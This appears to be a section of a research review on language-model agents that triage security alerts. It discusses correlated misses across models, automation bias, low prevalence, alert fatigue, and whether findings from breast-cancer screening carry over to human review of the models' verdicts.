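Using several agents protects against misses only if the agents miss different attacks. Together, the five common methods in ALERT-BENCH caught 199 of the 225 attack alerts, or 88%. Escalating everything that any of them flagged would also have sent reviewers 143 harmless alerts, 14% of the total. All five methods missed the other 26 attack alerts. If their misses had been unrelated, all five would have missed only about nine.

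That overlap is unsurprising for five versions of one model, but two models from different companies also shared misses. In the 300-alert subset, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3.5 9B each missed four attack alerts under AIDA and disagreed about only two alerts in total. They must therefore have shared at least three misses, when fewer than one would be expected by chance. Both models used the same instructions and search tools, and some attack alerts were nearly impossible to recognise. Three attack alerts in the full test were identical to harmless log lines apart from details such as the time, and AIDA missed all three. A second model may add little if it is given the same evidence as the first.

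People who consult the same model may also give more similar answers. In *LLMs in Cybersecurity* (Pekaric, Zech and Mattson, 2025), 10 master's students answered security questions with a language model's help and 11 without. The assisted group did better on most questions. On one harmless message in a phishing exercise, 88% of the assisted group answered correctly, compared with 18% of the others. The assisted group's answers also varied less, which is good when the model is right but makes a second person less useful as a check when it is wrong. With so few students, the study can only suggest that using a model makes answers more similar.

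### Which earlier findings carry over

Automation bias has the strongest direct evidence. In Bono's trial, security analysts missed more attacks after an AI agent had wrongly cleared them, and people in the experiments on explanations left most wrong advice uncorrected. These figures overstate the bias, because following a usually reliable verdict can be sensible, just as following a low rank can be. The trial was only 25 emails long, and the effect could be larger after months of the agent being nearly always right.

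The low-prevalence effect very likely applies to people who review a language model's output, because it depends on how often they see a signal, not on what sorted the alerts. If one alert in 1,000 is a real attack, about 8% of the alerts AIDA escalates would be attacks. Wolfe and colleagues' volunteers missed about half as many targets at a base rate of 10% as at 1%, so people reviewing escalated alerts should do better than people reviewing the unsorted pile. Reviewers who check a sample of closed alerts would have a harder task, because only about one in 32,000 of those alerts would be an attack, far below any base rate in the experiments.

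The effect may not apply to the model. A person who has dismissed 200 alerts begins to expect the next one to be harmless, but an agent that starts afresh with each alert is not influenced by earlier ones. CORTEX, for example, deletes an agent's working context after every alert. AIDA's recall fell only from 97% when 18% of alerts were attacks to 95% when 6% were, which is consistent with this idea, although the second figure is based on just 20 attacks. A system that stores past alerts or learns from analysts' dismissals could develop the same bias as a person.

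Alert fatigue probably carries over in part. Automated triage should ease a shortage of time, unless analysts spend the hours saved reading explanations. It may not end distrust. At a precision of 8%, about 12 of every 13 escalated alerts are harmless, and analysts who notice may start dismissing them as they did the old ones. Distrust may grow more slowly if each alert comes with evidence that analysts can check, since those interviewed by Alahmadi and colleagues disliked alerts without it. Fading attention is harder to predict. In Banstola and colleagues' field study at a university security centre, an analyst came to depend on the AI companion, but the researchers did not measure missed attacks.

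The gains seen in breast cancer screening are the least certain to transfer to language-model triage. They depended on the machine keeping nearly all cancers above the cut-off and on radiologists recognising more of the cancers they saw. AIDA's machine recall of 0.969 is similar to the 0.956 in the Spanish trial, so a language model can meet the first condition on at least one benchmark. The direct prompt's recall was 0.596, so analysts using it would find at most 59.6% of attacks, even if they made no mistakes on the shortened list. Analysts who recognise 70% of attacks in exhaustive review would therefore find fewer with it.

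With AIDA, those analysts would need a hit rate of at least 0.72 on the shortened list to do better than before, which is only slightly above their rate on the full set of alerts. But the harmless alerts on the shortened list would be the ones AIDA had misclassified, each with a written argument for why it looks like an attack. Neither ALERT-BENCH nor SIABench included human reviewers, and Tsegai and colleagues leave to future work how analysts would use AIDA's records. In the legal review test, the language model made the final decisions, so nobody had to identify anything in a list it had shortened.
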